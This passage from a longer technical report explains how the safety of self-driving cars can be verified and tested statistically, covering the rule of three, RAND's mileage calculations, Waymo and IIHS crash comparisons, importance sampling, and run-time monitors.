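This rule does not set an absolute limit such as θ. If λ is 0.99 and the best command is perfectly safe, the shield allows a command with a 1% chance of a collision. To keep that chance within 2.5 in a million, λ would have to be at least 0.9999975. The shield also allows the best command when it has only a 50% chance of avoiding a collision, because the car has to do something.

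Cano Córdoba compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake in 20 simulated car-park scenes of 20 seconds each. With the shield alone, jerk, the abruptness of speed changes, fell from 1.00 to 0.65 metres per second cubed, while the average distance to the pedestrian stayed at about four metres. With both systems running, the emergency brake was active 8% of the time instead of 19%. Twenty scenes is a small sample for such differences because the results varied widely between scenes.

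At each step, the model draws each pedestrian's new velocity at random from a bell curve, regardless of the previous velocity. The curve is wider for children than for adults. The shield therefore protects against a typical mixture of movements rather than the worst one. TEMPEST can also handle games between several players, so a maker could instead let the pedestrian choose the worst movement, as in the crossing calculation.

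The car runs a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian, which keeps the models small but leaves no guarantee when there are two. One shield might allow only braking and the other only accelerating. Cano Córdoba never saw this conflict, because hard braking is nearly always safe at parking speeds. Hard braking is less dependable on a fast road with a lorry close behind.

### Certificates from samples

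When nobody can write down equations for the whole system, engineers can run it many times and derive a certificate from the results. Suppose they fix a safety condition in advance and it holds in all of N independent runs. If the true chance of breaking the condition were ε or more, a clean record would have a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. To push that below α, the accepted chance of being misled, they need:

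N ≥ ln(1/α) / ε

With ε at 2.5 in a million and α at 5%, this gives the 1.2 million clean crossings mentioned earlier. Cutting ε tenfold takes ten times as many runs, while cutting α from 5% to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many.

The formula changes if engineers adjust the safety condition to fit the same runs. With d adjustable numbers, a standard result for scenario optimisation, which applies to problems of a suitable (convex) form, is:

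N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/α) + d)

With 20 adjustable numbers, the number of runs, N, rises to about 18 million. If each run lasts eight seconds, 1,000 simulators working in real time would need 1.7 days.

A certificate about single steps takes more samples to prove. He and colleagues describe one type, a set of safe states that the car is unlikely to leave from one step to the next. For the total risk to stay within θ over 80 steps, the chance of leaving the set must be at most 3 in 100 million per step. Proving that takes about 96 million samples by the first formula.

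All these runs draw pedestrians from some distribution, so the result is an average-case bound. For a worst-case bound, the maker has to test each pedestrian response separately. Testing ten responses would take about 21 million runs in total, with a 5% chance of being misled about any of them. The certificate would cover only those ten responses.

Estimating a probability takes many more runs than confirming a clean record. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) cites Hoeffding's inequality, under which N = ln(2/α) / (2ε²) runs are enough to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − α. The paper's 1,000 runs per scenario give a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. A margin as small as θ would take about 300 billion runs.

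In one study, researchers saved effort by testing short stretches of road, such as a bend or a roundabout, and combining the results into estimates for longer routes. Most estimates were close to those from simulating the whole route, but one was off by 12 percentage points. A car enters each stretch at the speed and position it had when it left the previous one, so the combined estimate is poor if few test runs on the next stretch started from similar conditions.

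### When the sensors are wrong

The 4-in-a-million chance of a missed detection in the crossing example has to come from data, and the proof would be false if that figure were too low. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a range instead of a single figure in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They studied a simulated car that brakes for a stationary vehicle only if a neural network, YOLO11, detects it.

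1. They recorded 181,000 detection results at different distances and divided the distances into bins.
2. For each bin, they calculated a confidence interval for the chance of detection.
3. They widened each interval to allow for changes within the bin, since the detector sees better at the near end than at the far end.
4. They put the intervals into the model, and PRISM found the highest and lowest chances of a collision that any values in the intervals allowed.

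All the intervals have to be correct at the same time, so with 42 bins, an overall confidence of 95% requires about 99.9% in each. Small bins contain little data, which makes their intervals wide, but large bins need more widening in the third step.

The car hit the obstacle in 330 of 500 test runs from 50 metres away at 20 metres a second. The calculated range contained the measured collision rate at every bin size, though it was wide for large bins. The range from an earlier method without confidence intervals never contained it.

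One weakness is that the 181,000 results came from only 500 approaches, or about 360 from each. Confidence intervals of this kind assume independent trials, but a detector that misses a car in one image is likely to miss it in the next.

The same mistake is more dangerous with two sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss the pedestrian at one crossing in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail at one crossing in a million, which is within θ. But suppose one crossing in 1,000 happens in a downpour, when each sensor fails half the time, so that downpours account for half of each sensor's failures. Both then fail together at about 250 crossings in a million, which is 100 times θ. Testing the sensors separately would not reveal the problem, because each sensor's overall failure rate is still one in 1,000.

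The maker could avoid assuming independence by using the better sensor's failure rate as an upper limit, because the two sensors cannot fail together more often than either one fails. This limit always holds, but here it is one in 1,000, or 400 times θ. A better solution is to include the downpour as a state in the model and measure how often the sensors fail together in it.

Other researchers are extending these methods. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, handle probability intervals that include zero, as when a detector might never miss at close range. Cleaveland and colleagues exclude such intervals because their algorithm needs to know which events are possible. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model and bounds every observation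 the model can produce. The proof does not cover real images unlike any the model can produce.

### How far the results reach

Four results from 2025 and 2026, all from simulators, show the present scale.

| Study | What the analysis covered | Size | Probability | Time or runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaveland and colleagues | Braking for a stationary car | 181,000 detection results | Range containing a crash rate of about 66% | 1,000 simulator runs |
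| Cano Córdoba | Parking among pedestrians | One shield per pedestrian | Relative limit λ only | 20 test scenes of 20 seconds |
| Ghalan and colleagues | Steering in poor visibility | 5,152 to 101,888 neurons | None; a fixed limit on drift | A few minutes per case |
| Pomalapally and colleagues | A trained driver on seven routes | Four types of road | Estimates of 38% to 96% for one driving rule | 1,000 runs per road type |

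None of these comes near 2.5 in a million for a complete car. The braking study confirms that its method gives valid bounds for a system that usually crashes. Confirming this at a crash probability of one in a million would be much harder, because 500 test runs would almost certainly include no crashes to compare with the bound.

### Too loose or too simple

As noted earlier, He and colleagues criticize proofs that cover every case for giving limits too loose to be useful. But narrower assumptions, for instance about how far a disturbance can push the car, can miss rare cases.

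*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) gives an example of a loose bound. It describes software that predicts where other cars will go and blocks any move that could bring its own car too close. The paper puts the chance that another car leaves its predicted margin at no more than 1/(2κ²), where κ is the width of the margin in standard deviations. This bound assumes little about how drivers deviate, but meeting a limit of 2.5 in a million requires a κ of 447, or a margin of over 1,300 metres with the paper's example standard deviation of three metres. If deviations followed a bell curve, 14 metres would be enough, but Cheng and colleagues found that bell curves badly underestimate rare swerves.

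Defenders can answer that a loose bound errs on the safe side, because any car that passes meets the limit, though a car that fails may also meet it and only need a better proof. More data and finer models also tighten the bound. The alternative that He and colleagues prefer, averaging over a distribution of traffic, depends on the distribution being right.

The dilemma is less severe when engineers use proof only where good models exist. *ScenicProver* (2025), a software framework, combines proofs in the proof-checking language Lean 4 with test results and stated assumptions, and records which of these supports each conclusion. Its examples include an emergency-braking system with several sensors. For the crossing, a maker could prove that the checker's logic is correct, measure the sensors' performance, and take the braking limits from physics. The final bound would still be only as good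 as the sensor data, but an assessor would know to examine that data.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, object to using probability as the measure of risk because, like any yes-or-no limit, it ignores severity, and because it counts a danger one second away the same as one ten seconds away. They propose adding up the expected costs of events, with higher costs for more severe events and lower weights for later ones. This seems useful for choosing a vehicle's next action, but it suits a public guarantee less well, because a collision injures a pedestrian just as badly after ten seconds as after one. A regulator can account for severity more simply by setting a separate θ for each kind of close encounter.

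## Testing the bound with driving data and simulation

A driving record covers the whole car at once, including the cameras and neural networks, whose performance usually has to be assumed in a proof. But close encounters are rare, so a maker needs a great many crossings to show that the car stays within its limit, and far more to show this for a response that few pedestrians make. Each way of learning more from fewer crossings relies on an assumption that the driving record can't confirm. The crossing figures are illustrative, with θ still at 2.5 in a million.

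### The rule of three

The earlier formula for a clean record, N ≥ ln(1/α) / ε, has a simple form at 95% confidence. With α at 5%, ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3. If a car gets through n independent crossings without a close encounter, the 95% upper limit on p, the chance of one per crossing, is therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a θ of 2.5 in a million, it gives the 1.2 million clean crossings above. At 20 an hour, those crossings take 60,000 hours, or six days for the fleet of 1,000 cars.

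The death rate that matches this θ is one per 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly takes 300 million hours without a death at a crossing, or 82 years for the same fleet. Counting close encounters is 5,000 times faster, but only if one close encounter in 5,000 is fatal, which is the least certain figure used to set θ.

The rule also assumes that the log is complete. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may also fail to record how close it came. If the log misses half of all close encounters, 1.2 million crossings with none recorded support no limit lower than 5 in a million. If all six days of driving were dry, the log would also provide no evidence about driving in rain.

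Even a car that is safer than the limit may fail a test that allows no close encounters. A car with a true rate of half θ has a 22% chance of completing 1.2 million crossings without one, and a car at a tenth of θ has a 74% chance. The maker can allow for some close encounters by driving further. Demonstrating the same limit takes 1.9 million crossings with one close encounter and 4.2 million with five.

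The maker has to fix the length of the test in advance, though. If it restarts the count after every close encounter, a car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, and about even odds of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A regulator therefore needs to see every attempt.

### Pedestrians who rarely appear

The worst-case bound has to hold for each response separately. If one pedestrian in 1,000 hesitates midway, the cars must make 1.2 billion crossings to meet 1.2 million people who hesitate. That would take 60 million hours, which is more than 16 years for the fleet of 1,000 cars, or 300 days for 20,000 cars.

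A driving record long enough to test the average risk can miss a serious fault in a rare case. The car from the earlier example has a close encounter in 2.9 of every 100 million crossings on average, but in 10 of every million when the pedestrian hesitates, which is four times the worst-case bound θ. It still has about a 97% chance of completing the 1.2 million test crossings without a close encounter, because only about 1,200 of them would involve a hesitating pedestrian. By the rule of three, 1,200 such crossings without a close encounter show only that the chance of one when the pedestrian hesitates is below one in 400, which is 1,000 times θ.

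The maker could stage the hesitation on a test track, but 1.2 million trials would take more than two years at one trial a minute, day and night. Actors who know a car is coming, or dummies on rails, may also hesitate differently from people in the street.

### RAND's mileage study

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe. They compared the fleet with American human drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

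| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

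The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to the human death rate. The 8.8 billion figure is much higher because measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and deaths are rare. The 11 billion figure allows for luck in both directions, since a fleet no safer than human drivers could have a good run and one that is 20% safer could have a bad run. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

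Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release and would need other methods.

The arithmetic still holds, but fleets are now far larger than the report assumed. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the smallest mileage RAND gave for deaths. The cars drove most of those miles after they had begun carrying passengers, so the total does not show how to establish safety before release.

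### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, its rate is 0.01, 95% lower than the human rate of 0.21. The reduction varies a lot with the type of crash.

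| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers over the same miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, regardless of fault. This probably explains why front-to-rear crashes have fallen least, since a car cannot easily prevent another vehicle from hitting it from behind.

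The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. It also raises the human injury rate because the government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because no one publishes human mileage by hour. The comparison also includes little driving in snow, which is rare in these cities.

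Seven pedestrian crashes are few enough for chance to affect the count substantially. Under the exact method that Waymo applies to its crash rates, seven observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of between 2.8 and 14.4. If the human figure of 93 is correct, the true reduction lies between about 84% and 97%. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do on these streets, but it cannot show whether Waymo meets a θ of 2.5 in a million. Testing that would require counts of close encounters and occupied crossings, which the published data do not include.

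Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. A rough calculation supports this. Independent figures, described below, show that human drivers are involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo's rate would be significantly lower only if its cars had been involved in at most one. Even if they cut fatal crashes by 80%, they would need to drive about 290 million miles to have a four-in-five chance of showing a significant reduction. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it may be able to make this comparison soon.

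The result will depend on which deaths are included. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A comparison that ignores fault would include this death if the human figures include similar ones. When only a handful of deaths are expected, one such case can determine whether the difference is statistically significant.

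### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Companies filed 1,692 records between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents, and excluding those that were off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes left 736.

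The researchers then read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They concluded that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported only 22% of the incidents. This makes the figures for autonomous vehicles and human drivers more comparable without guessing how many crashes human drivers leave unreported, but it relies on judgement, and some descriptions had large parts blacked out.

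Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The results for people outside cars were much less certain:

- Waymo had one crash with a pedestrian. The ratio was 0.24, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69.
- It had three with cyclists. The ratio was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

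Both intervals include 1, so this sample could not show a difference for either group. Waymo's larger and newer record does show a difference, but its analysis has not had the same outside check.

Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car and that airbag crashes, which do not depend on who is on board, fell by a similar amount. Waymo's reply answers most of the objection, but it does not show how much of the fall in injuries is due to empty seats.

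The study contains little about other companies. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, accounted for 141 of the 736 incidents and Zoox for 53, but neither published the mileage needed to calculate a rate, and no national rule requires them to. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles by month and place, and warn that reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

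IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Campaigners object to using human drivers as the standard, and a headline in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Archives* calls that bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average driver does not make a car safe. They also mention a federal investigation of a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

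In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes two people who compare robotaxis to a medical trial. A neurosurgeon argues that the benefit is now so large that, as in a successful trial, withholding the treatment would be wrong. A critic says that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted. The critic's comparison is weak because doctors judge a trial by comparing deaths in the treated group with deaths in the untreated group. The neurosurgeon's comparison is flawed because a trial tests one fixed drug, while a robotaxi's software keeps changing.

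### Starting from what the maker already knows

Bayesian inference can use what the maker knew before driving began, which the rule of three leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior, a degree of belief in each possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence comes in. But few people can honestly state a belief about every possible rate, and when failures are rare the answer depends heavily on what they state.

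Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less prior information. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) need only one statement of confidence, such as "I am 90% sure that this car is 100 times better than the limit", and a minimum possible failure rate for any car. Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do.

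Under the least favourable prior for a clean record, the car either only just achieves its target, ε, or is only just worse than the limit, p. A clean record of n crossings multiplies the odds that the car achieves its target by about e raised to the power n(p − ε). Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the driving has to multiply them by only about 2.1. One who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171.

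The table applies this to the crossing and to RAND's death rate for human drivers. In both cases the target is 100 times better than the limit.

| Confidence before any driving | Clean crossings needed for θ | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300,000 | 69 million |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 273 million |
| 10% | 2.1 million | 476 million |
| Rule of three | 1.2 million | 275 million |

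The saving therefore comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence that the rate is 100 times better than the limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a maker could justify this confidence with simulation or with a simple safety system that engineers can verify, like the checker around a driving network. That is reasonable for the checker's logic, but the rate also depends on the sensors and the people in the road, which makes it harder to be 90% sure.

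The method is also very sensitive to a single failure. Suppose the maker expects 300,000 clean crossings to be enough, but one crossing produces a close encounter. Under the prior that is then least favourable, a good car is almost perfect and would practically never have had that encounter. With the paper's floor of one failure in 10¹⁵, confidence drops from 95% to nearly zero. The maker would need about 9 million crossings to return to 95%, compared with 1.9 million by the ordinary count.

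In the talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) calls it "brittle" for this reason. Popov is a researcher at City St George's, University of London, where some of the method's developers also worked. His main objection is that a single rate per mile mixes sunny days with heavy rain. He prefers to estimate a rate for each set of conditions and how often the car meets them, then combine the two.

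A car can break the limit when nothing has gone wrong on the road, because more of its crossings take place at night. Suppose the estimated chance of a close encounter is 0.5 in a million by day and 10 in a million at night, with 5% of crossings at night. The average is about 1 in a million. If a quarter of crossings then take place at night, the average rises to 2.9 in a million and the car breaks the limit. A clean record would lower both estimates, but it might not lower them enough to meet the limit. An assessor who tracked only the total would see a run of clean crossings and grow more confident.

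Popov's separate rates also help people whose exposure is unusual. A car that spends every afternoon outside a school meets a different mix of conditions from the fleet's average, and people near it need the rate for that mix. But each set of conditions needs its own data, which brings back the problem of the rare response.

### Extrapolating from near misses to collisions

Extreme value theory uses the mildly dangerous events in a record to estimate how often much worse ones happen. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years from a few decades of river levels. Applied to driving, it uses the margins by which a car avoided collisions to estimate how often the car will collide.

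Suppose that in 1.2 million crossings the car never hit a pedestrian, but cleared the pedestrian by less than one second 1,000 times, by less than 0.75 seconds 100 times, and by less than half a second ten times. The count falls tenfold with each quarter-second reduction in the gap. If the pattern continues, there would be one case below a quarter of a second and 0.1 cases at zero, which is a collision. This gives an estimate of one collision in 12 million crossings.

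The theory gives a reason to expect a regular pattern. Far enough into the tail, the chance that a margin is smaller than the cut-off by more than y usually follows a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution:

Pr(more than y beyond the cut-off) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how quickly the events become rarer, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. The tenfold steps above correspond to ξ close to zero. With the same σ, collisions are about five times as common as estimated if ξ is 0.05, and about 23 times rarer if it is −0.05. With 1,000 near events, an analyst could hardly tell these three cases apart, so the estimate ranges from about one collision in 2.3 million crossings to one in 275 million.

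The estimate also assumes that collisions are more extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. That assumption can fail when the software does not detect the pedestrian at all. Extreme value theory seems most useful as a warning, because an estimated collision rate that is too high gives the maker reason to act before anyone is hurt. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that the car is safe.

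### Making rare events common in simulation

Pedestrians rarely hesitate, but in a simulator the maker can have every pedestrian do so. At eight seconds each, the 1.2 million trials take 1,000 simulators less than three hours.

The same idea works for failures inside the car. In the earlier proof, the sensors missed a pedestrian 4 times in a million, and half of those misses led to a close encounter if the pedestrian froze, a risk of 2 in a million. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 runs would almost certainly show no close encounters. If engineers raise the chance of a miss to 1 in 100, the 10,000 runs contain about 100 misses and 50 close encounters. Misses are now 2,500 times more common than in reality, so each close encounter is given a weight of 1/2,500. The weighted total is 0.02 close encounters in 10,000 runs, or 2 in a million, which matches the proof. Without raising the miss rate,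 it would take about 25 million runs to see 50 close encounters.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. In symbols, with N runs drawn from a deliberately dangerous distribution Q instead of the real distribution P:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ f(s) × P(s)/Q(s)

As before, f(s) is 1 for a scenario s that ends in a close encounter and 0 otherwise.

Choosing Q is hard when a scenario involves several road users over many seconds. He and colleagues describe two obstacles. The number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables, and nearly all ordinary driving data carry little information about failures, so software learns from them very slowly. The best-known attempt to get round this is a 2023 study in Nature by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues. They trained simulated traffic with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, but used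 only the moments that mattered for safety. The trained vehicles drove normally most of the time and made a dangerous move at a well-chosen moment. The researchers found that this method measured crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. They also used it to test a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic.

This speeds up the counting, but the estimate still depends on P, the real frequency of each scenario. If the sensors miss pedestrians 12 times in a million and the simulation assumes 4, the estimate will be three times too low, however many runs there are. A worst-case bound avoids part of this problem, because the maker can test each human response separately without knowing how common it is. The maker still needs accurate failure rates for the equipment and simulated pedestrians who hesitate as real people do.

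A badly chosen Q can also hide a danger. Suppose 1% of real pedestrians run, but the engineers focus on hesitation and choose a Q under which only 1 in 100,000 simulated pedestrians run. There is then a 90% chance that 10,000 simulations include no runner. Without one, the estimate would look precise but leave out running entirely. Checking the results with a second, quite different Q is a sensible precaution.

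Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This suggests that the cars avoid many typical human errors. However, crashes between human drivers don't include mistakes that only software would make, so these simulations can't show what new crashes the cars might cause.

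### Software updates and new cities

All of these calculations assume that the car stays the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that a serious failure usually leads to a redesign, which can make the earlier data obsolete. Even a good update changes which mistakes the car makes.

Waymo's published comparison pools all its software versions. Waymo argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each. Both points are true, but the pooled rate is not the rate of any single version on the road. If a new version were worse than a very safe older one, the older version's miles could keep the pooled rate low for some time. Waymo says it checks each new release separately, with other methods, before the cars use it.

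How much driving it takes to retest after an update depends on the claim. A fleet of 1,000 cars can repeat the 1.2 million crossings in six days, so it could renew its average-case evidence after every release. It could not do so for hesitation, which takes 16 years, or for deaths. For those claims, the maker has to argue that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues argue that if a simple safety system determines how often the car fails overall, and that system stays the same, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the driving network changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new network makes different mistakes, and the safety system may be worse at catching them. They also tried to forecast progress from how often human safety drivers had to take over during 51 months of Waymo's tests. Models from software engineering,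 corrected for their past errors, were useful for planning tests. The researchers warn that fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean a safer car, because drivers who come to trust a car may be less likely to step in when they should.

Evidence weakens in a similar way when the vehicles move to a new city. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and the reduction relative to human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. This wide spread across five cities is the best available guide to what might happen in a sixth.

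The first months in a city give little information about the worst crashes. After more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers would have had, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having no such serious crashes. In Austin, by contrast, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes.

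The operating domain can also change within a city. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets because it still has few freeway miles. A good record on those streets is weak evidence of how the cars will handle a closed ramp, and even a very large total of miles can include few examples of a particular hazard.

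A maker could still use evidence from the previous version by giving each of its crossings a reduced weight. If ten million clean crossings each count for a tenth, they add up to one million, and the new version needs only 200,000 more. The weight is a judgement, but the maker can check it against the results of past updates. If one in five of those updates made close encounters noticeably more common, a tenth may be too high.

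## Combining proof and data into a decision to deploy

Proofs depend on their world models, and driving records contain few rare responses. A maker can combine proof and data by proving a bound within the model, then using driving records to find out how often the model is wrong. The crossing figures, including the θ of 2.5 in a million per crossing, are illustrative.

### Adding the two risks

At any crossing, the world model either describes the situation or fails to. A close encounter can happen in both cases, so:

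Pr(close encounter) ≤ verified bound + Pr(model fails)

The model fails when something at the crossing falls outside what it allows, such as a road more slippery than it assumes. The inequality treats every model failure as a close encounter, which is pessimistic. A tighter version multiplies the last term by the chance that a model failure leads to one:

Pr(close encounter) ≤ verified bound + Pr(model fails) × Pr(close encounter | model fails)

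For a worst-case guarantee, the inequality has to hold separately for each human response.

For very small probabilities, the model-failure term can easily be the larger one. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about disasters such as asteroid impacts. A reported one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe assumes that the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure.

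A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Flaws can enter through the theory, the model or the calculations. In the crossing proof, these are the physics of braking, the description of the street and the verifier's code. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

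Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated probability is almost zero, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because nearly any other value is higher. This is their reply to the objection that doubt could just as well lower the probability. The same reasoning applies to a verified bound of one in a million.

They also suggest adding a second, independent argument to guard against this, since both would then have to be wrong. Driving data can provide one. Suppose the proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake, and a car with that mistake would have a close encounter at 1 in 1,000 crossings. The possible mistake then adds one in a million to the risk, as much as the verified bound. But such a car has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 crossings without a close encounter, and the example's fleet of 1,000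 cars meets that many in half an hour. After a clean record of that length, the possible mistake adds at most 0.04 in a million, whatever rate of close encounters it would cause. This works only if the mistake shows up at ordinary crossings. If it concerns pedestrians who hesitate, who make up 1 in 1,000, the 10,000 crossings include only about ten of them.

### Working out the remaining allowance

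Suppose the maker has verified a bound of 1 in a million. With θ at 2.5 in a million, that leaves 1.5 in a million for model failure. By the rule of three, the fleet must complete 2 million crossings without a model failure to show that the rate is no higher than this, which takes ten days. A crossing has 80 time steps, so under the formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give for errors that can occur at each step, the chance of model error must stay below about 2 in 100 million per step.

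Most model failures are harmless. For example, a slippery road matters little when the pedestrian stays on the kerb. If only 1 failure in 100 leads to a close encounter, the car can have 150 model failures per million crossings and stay within the accepted limit. Showing that its failure rate is this low takes 20,000 crossings without a model failure, which the fleet completes in an hour.

The 1 in 100 needs evidence too. By the rule of three, the maker has to observe about 300 model failures without a close encounter. At 150 failures per million crossings, that takes 2 million crossings, so relying on the road for both figures saves no driving. The maker has to cause the failures deliberately, for example by wetting a test track or covering a camera. Each figure then has a 5% chance of being wrong, and keeping the combined chance to 5% takes about 25,000 crossings and 370 staged failures.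 The staged failures also have to resemble the ones that happen in traffic, which is harder to show than either number.

Without any proof, 1.2 million clean crossings are enough to test the average risk, which is fewer than the 2 million needed with one. The proof helps with rare responses, such as hesitation. Testing the car directly on pedestrians who hesitate takes 1.2 billion crossings, but every crossing tests the proof's assumption about how well the brakes grip, because grip doesn't depend on the pedestrian. Crossings by other pedestrians can't test assumptions that do depend on how the pedestrian responds. For instance, a camera might detect someone who stands still in the road less reliably than someone who walks.

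### Monitors that check assumptions on the road

Driving data is most useful when it tests the assumptions of the proof. The maker can test some assumptions continually. For example, every hard stop provides a measurement of the road's grip, so the maker can see how close the car comes to the assumed limit without waiting for a failure. Missed pedestrians are harder to count because the car doesn't record people it fails to detect. To find them, the maker needs a separate sensor or people to review the recordings.

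Dalrymple and colleagues' outline of a safe vehicle includes run-time monitors, which check the proof's assumptions while the car drives. Suppose the proof assumes braking at 7 metres per second squared, and the monitor detects that the road allows only 4. From 10 metres a second, the car now needs 17.5 metres to stop instead of 12.1. If it slows to 8 metres a second, it can stop within 12.1 metres again.

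Monitors have blind spots:

- They check only the assumptions that engineers thought to list.
- A monitor that uses the same camera as the driving software may miss the same pedestrian.
- Some warnings come too late. A car that measures grip by braking learns that the road is icy when it already needs to stop.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, add that nobody can measure a monitor's effectiveness without reference to the car it supervises. Suppose one version of the driving software makes 100 dangerous errors per million crossings and the monitor catches all but one. An update cuts the errors to 20, but they all occur in fog, where the monitor catches only half. The monitor now misses 10 errors per million crossings instead of one, so the car is ten times more dangerous even though its software makes fewer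 errors.

Bishop and colleagues think a monitor could be simple enough to be almost certainly free of faults in a mine or factory, where it might only have to brake for fixed obstacles. They don't claim this for public roads, where dangers are more complex and passengers expect reasonable journey times.

### Staged deployment

Much of this evidence comes only from driving in traffic, so makers start with a few cars and add more as the record grows. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and work out how fast the fleet can grow:

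1. The assessor states a prior confidence, P, that the car has no dangerous fault at all.
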